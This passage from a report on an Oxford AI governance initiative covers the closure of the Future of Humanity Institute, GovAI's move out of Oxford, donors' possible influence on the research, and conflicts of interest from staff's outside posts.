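The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) closed with a large part of its biggest grant unspent. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 as a three-year project, with money from James Martin's gift. According to the institute's final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), the School gave it £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012. The School gave another £1.2 million for 2012 to 2014 through a programme on future technology. The School supplied 60 per cent of FHI's money up to 2016, and the rest came from private donors and the reinsurance company Amlin.

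The School paid, but the Faculty of Philosophy housed the institute and handled its appointments. This split mattered more after Open Philanthropy became the main funder, giving £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, at the time the largest grant in the Faculty's history. FHI grew to around 40 staff, but the Faculty had little capacity to process new appointments, and in 2020 it froze the institute's hiring and fundraising. In late 2023 the Faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

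Sandberg, who worked at FHI for most of its existence, blames "a gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". He reports that it took 308 emails to get one small grant into FHI's account after the funder and the University had both approved it. He also accepts that FHI was partly at fault because it put too little effort into university politics, misjudged how other parts of Oxford would take its messages, and kept an informal structure for too long as it grew.

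Tom Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* (2024) gives more of the other side. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former FHI administrator, wrote that the institute "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Many of the offences were small, such as travelling without risk assessments. But FHI had also become larger than the faculty that housed it, and most of its researchers were not philosophers. It once asked Open Philanthropy to press Oxford's vice-chancellor to give it more autonomy, and FHI staff told Ough that the request was badly received. They also discussed joining a college, moving to the physics department and leaving Oxford altogether, but none of these plans succeeded.

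The University has said much less. It told the Oxford Times that it regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and had decided to close FHI after doing so. In its statement in Cherwell's *Institute accused of 'eugenics on steroids' shut down by Oxford University*, it called the decision "difficult" and thanked the researchers, but again gave no specific reason. Bostrom told Ough that the University's stated reason was a lack of operational capacity to manage the institute.

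In January 2023 Bostrom apologised for a racist email he wrote in 1996. The University suspended him while it investigated, then concluded that he did not hold racist views. According to Bostrom, the University said that the email had nothing to do with the closure. The email further damaged FHI's reputation, but it cannot explain the freeze, which began more than two years before the email became public.

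Most of the detailed evidence comes from people who worked at FHI, and the Faculty's chair declined to comment to Ough. Still, both sides say that FHI's host found it hard to administer. Donations could not make up for that, because the Faculty controlled whether FHI could hire anyone.

The Initiative is in a better position than FHI was in some ways. Its host, the School, exists to support research across departments and has let it recruit lawyers, mathematicians and political scientists. FHI found it nearly impossible to appoint senior staff from disciplines outside philosophy. The Initiative is also smaller than FHI was at its peak, and AI governance is a much more conventional subject than it was in 2005. But the School supports most programmes only for a few years. If the Initiative later had to move into a single department, it could face the same difficulties as FHI. TAIG already needs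 Engineering Science and Computer Science to admit its students.

A second Oxford institute, the Global Priorities Institute, closed at the end of July 2025. Founded in 2018, it studied how people can do the most good. Open Philanthropy had recommended two grants totalling £2,395,000 towards its operating costs, following earlier support. In November 2024, Ough had cited it as a comparable group that had survived the Faculty of Philosophy. The institute has given no reason for closing on its website, so its closure is evidence only that a major donor and a university home do not guarantee survival.

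### The Centre for the Governance of AI

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) grew after leaving Oxford. It began in 2017 as a programme within FHI, led by the political scientist Allan Dafoe, and became the institute's largest team. In 2021 Dafoe had the chance to take a senior job at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. GovAI explained at the time that the University had said he could not hold both posts, and that the centre's Oxford status depended on his own. GovAI therefore became a nonprofit, which it had already considered, partly because administration would cost much less. Sandberg mentions only one reason for the move, the wish to escape the Faculty's restrictions.

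After leaving the university, GovAI first operated under the legal authority of a charity, Effective Ventures, and 2025 was its first full year as an independent organisation. GovAI spent $11.9 million that year, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). This was almost double its 2024 spending and about twice the total of the Initiative's three documented grants. By the end of the year it had 40 full-time staff and had moved its UK office from Oxford to London.

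The Initiative could not easily leave Oxford as GovAI did. Most of GovAI's members already worked outside Oxford when it left. A nonprofit could not award TAIG's students their Oxford degrees, and the TAIG grant is to the University, so the Initiative could not simply take the money with it. The Initiative is, however, less exposed to one person's departure than GovAI was, because it has two directors in different departments, although Trager seems to run it from day to day.

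GovAI is independent of Oxford but still depends on donors. Its 2025 funders included Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also made the Initiative's known grants. If both funders lost interest in AI governance, GovAI and the Initiative would have to look for new money at the same time.

### Could donors shape the research?

Critics of donors' influence on AI research have named some of the Initiative's donors, but no published criticism appears to name the Initiative itself. In *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'*, a 2022 essay in Wired, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru criticised the funders of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. She argued that they had directed AI research towards speculative dangers from superhuman systems and away from the harm that AI already does. The billionaires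 she listed included Moskovitz and Tallinn. The philosopher Émile Torres has criticised the ideas more than the funding, and called FHI's work "eugenics on steroids", according to Cherwell.

Other critics worry more about companies. When GovAI announced its departure from Oxford, one reader asked how it could study the regulation of AI companies with a DeepMind employee as co-leader. GovAI replied that its work had rarely taken a position on whether there should be more or less regulation, and that people with a clear conflict of interest would withdraw from the relevant decision. It later promised to refuse donations that it believed might compromise its independence or accuracy. The same reader objected that such judgements are subjective and that money is tempting, and suggested requiring the whole board to approve any donation from outside effective altruism.

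Donors can influence research by choosing which work to pay for, even if they don't tell anyone what to conclude. In FHI's early years, Sandberg says, its researchers sometimes had to take on less relevant topics "just to pay the bills", and much of their work was for a European Union project on the ethics of human enhancement. Open Philanthropy's later grants were unrestricted, so FHI could choose its own subjects. Sandberg recommends long-term funding with few restrictions on topic, and considers this more valuable than a large sum. The TAIG grant is fairly long and large, but it is restricted.

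It is harder to tell whether the grant changed the Initiative's aims. The Initiative was already calling for more work on technical AI governance three months before the date of the grant, so the donor may have paid for work the Initiative had already chosen. But applicants tend to propose what they think a funder will like, and Open Philanthropy's interest in AI risk was well known. The Initiative still works on law, geopolitics, finance and unequal access to AI, but the grant has shifted the balance towards technical work. Seven new doctoral students a year is a lot for an organisation with ten listed staff, and no known grant pays for a similar number of students in law or politics.

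The donors' investments are another possible conflict of interest. Tallinn led the first big funding round of the AI company Anthropic in 2021, and Moskovitz took part. The Initiative studies rules for AI developers, and those rules could affect the value of such investments. There is no public evidence that either man has tried to influence the Initiative's findings.

### What protects the Initiative's independence

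Oxford has a Committee to Review Donations and Research Funding, which considers legal, ethical and reputational problems with prospective funders. When journalists ask about controversial gifts, the University usually answers that donors have no say in the research programmes of the posts they fund. This should prevent a donor from choosing the Initiative's conclusions or vetoing a paper, but a donor can still offer money for one subject only.

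FHI tried to use Open Philanthropy against the vice-chancellor, but the University did not give FHI the autonomy it wanted, even though Open Philanthropy had funded the largest grant in the Faculty's history. This is some evidence that Oxford can resist a major donor. A small nonprofit might have found it harder to refuse.

British law also protects academic freedom, meaning academics' right to question accepted ideas and express unpopular opinions without risking their jobs. In practice this gives less protection to a researcher on a two-year contract, who may depend on the next grant for a job. FHI's remaining staff lost their posts when the Faculty decided not to renew their contracts.

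Disclosure is weaker. Academic journals usually require authors to name their funders, but policy reports and working papers often have no such rule. Readers of the Initiative's reports could more easily judge possible conflicts of interest if it published a full list of donors and the purpose of each grant.

The Initiative does not appear to have published its own conflict-of-interest policy. Oxford requires its employees to declare conflicts, but many of the Initiative's affiliates work for other organisations. GovAI has a public policy that requires people with a moderate or strong conflict to withdraw from the decision, and those with a strong conflict must also keep their opinions to themselves. GovAI does not accept donations from for-profit organisations. The published policy is partly out of date, since it still describes Effective Ventures as GovAI's legal host.

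### Outside posts

The Initiative's closest outside ties are with GovAI. The table combines the Initiative's listings with GovAI's annual report and GovAI's *Team* page from later in 2026.

| Person | Role at the Initiative | Outside post | Is the outside post current? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Trager | Co-director | International Governance Lead, GovAI | Yes, in 2026 |
| Ben Garfinkel | Postdoctoral researcher | Executive Director, GovAI | Yes, in 2026 |
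| Toby Ord | Senior researcher | Board member, GovAI | Apparently not; on the board in early 2026 but missing from the later page |
| Andrew Sutton | Research affiliate | Affiliate, GovAI | Yes, in 2026 |
| Allan Dafoe | Visiting fellow in 2024 | Senior Director of Frontier Strategy and Governance, Google DeepMind | Yes, in 2026 |

The table treats the Ben Garfinkel on the Initiative's April 2026 staff list as GovAI's director. They are very likely the same person, because GovAI's director has a doctorate in international relations from Oxford and worked at FHI.

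Trager, the Initiative's director, does research with GovAI as well as holding a post there. GovAI's list of 2025 publications includes a survey on thresholds for advanced AI that he wrote with its staff and others, and an article on the French AI summit. He is also listed as a member of an expert group on AI futures at the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. These posts give the Initiative access to policymakers and to a much larger research staff.

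They also create a fairly ordinary conflict, because the Initiative and GovAI study similar questions and seek money from the same donors. Trager and Garfinkel may have to decide which organisation should lead a project or apply for a grant. Neither organisation has publicly explained how they handle this.

In 2021 Oxford would not let Dafoe combine his University post with a job at DeepMind, yet by 2024 he was a visiting fellow at the Initiative while working at DeepMind. The two decisions may be consistent, because a visiting fellow does not normally run a research centre or manage its staff. A fellow from DeepMind can tell researchers how a leading AI company makes decisions, which is difficult to learn from outside. But AI rules would directly affect DeepMind, so the risk to the Initiative's independence is greatest if he advises on research about those rules. His current biography on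 GovAI's page does not mention the fellowship, so it may have ended.
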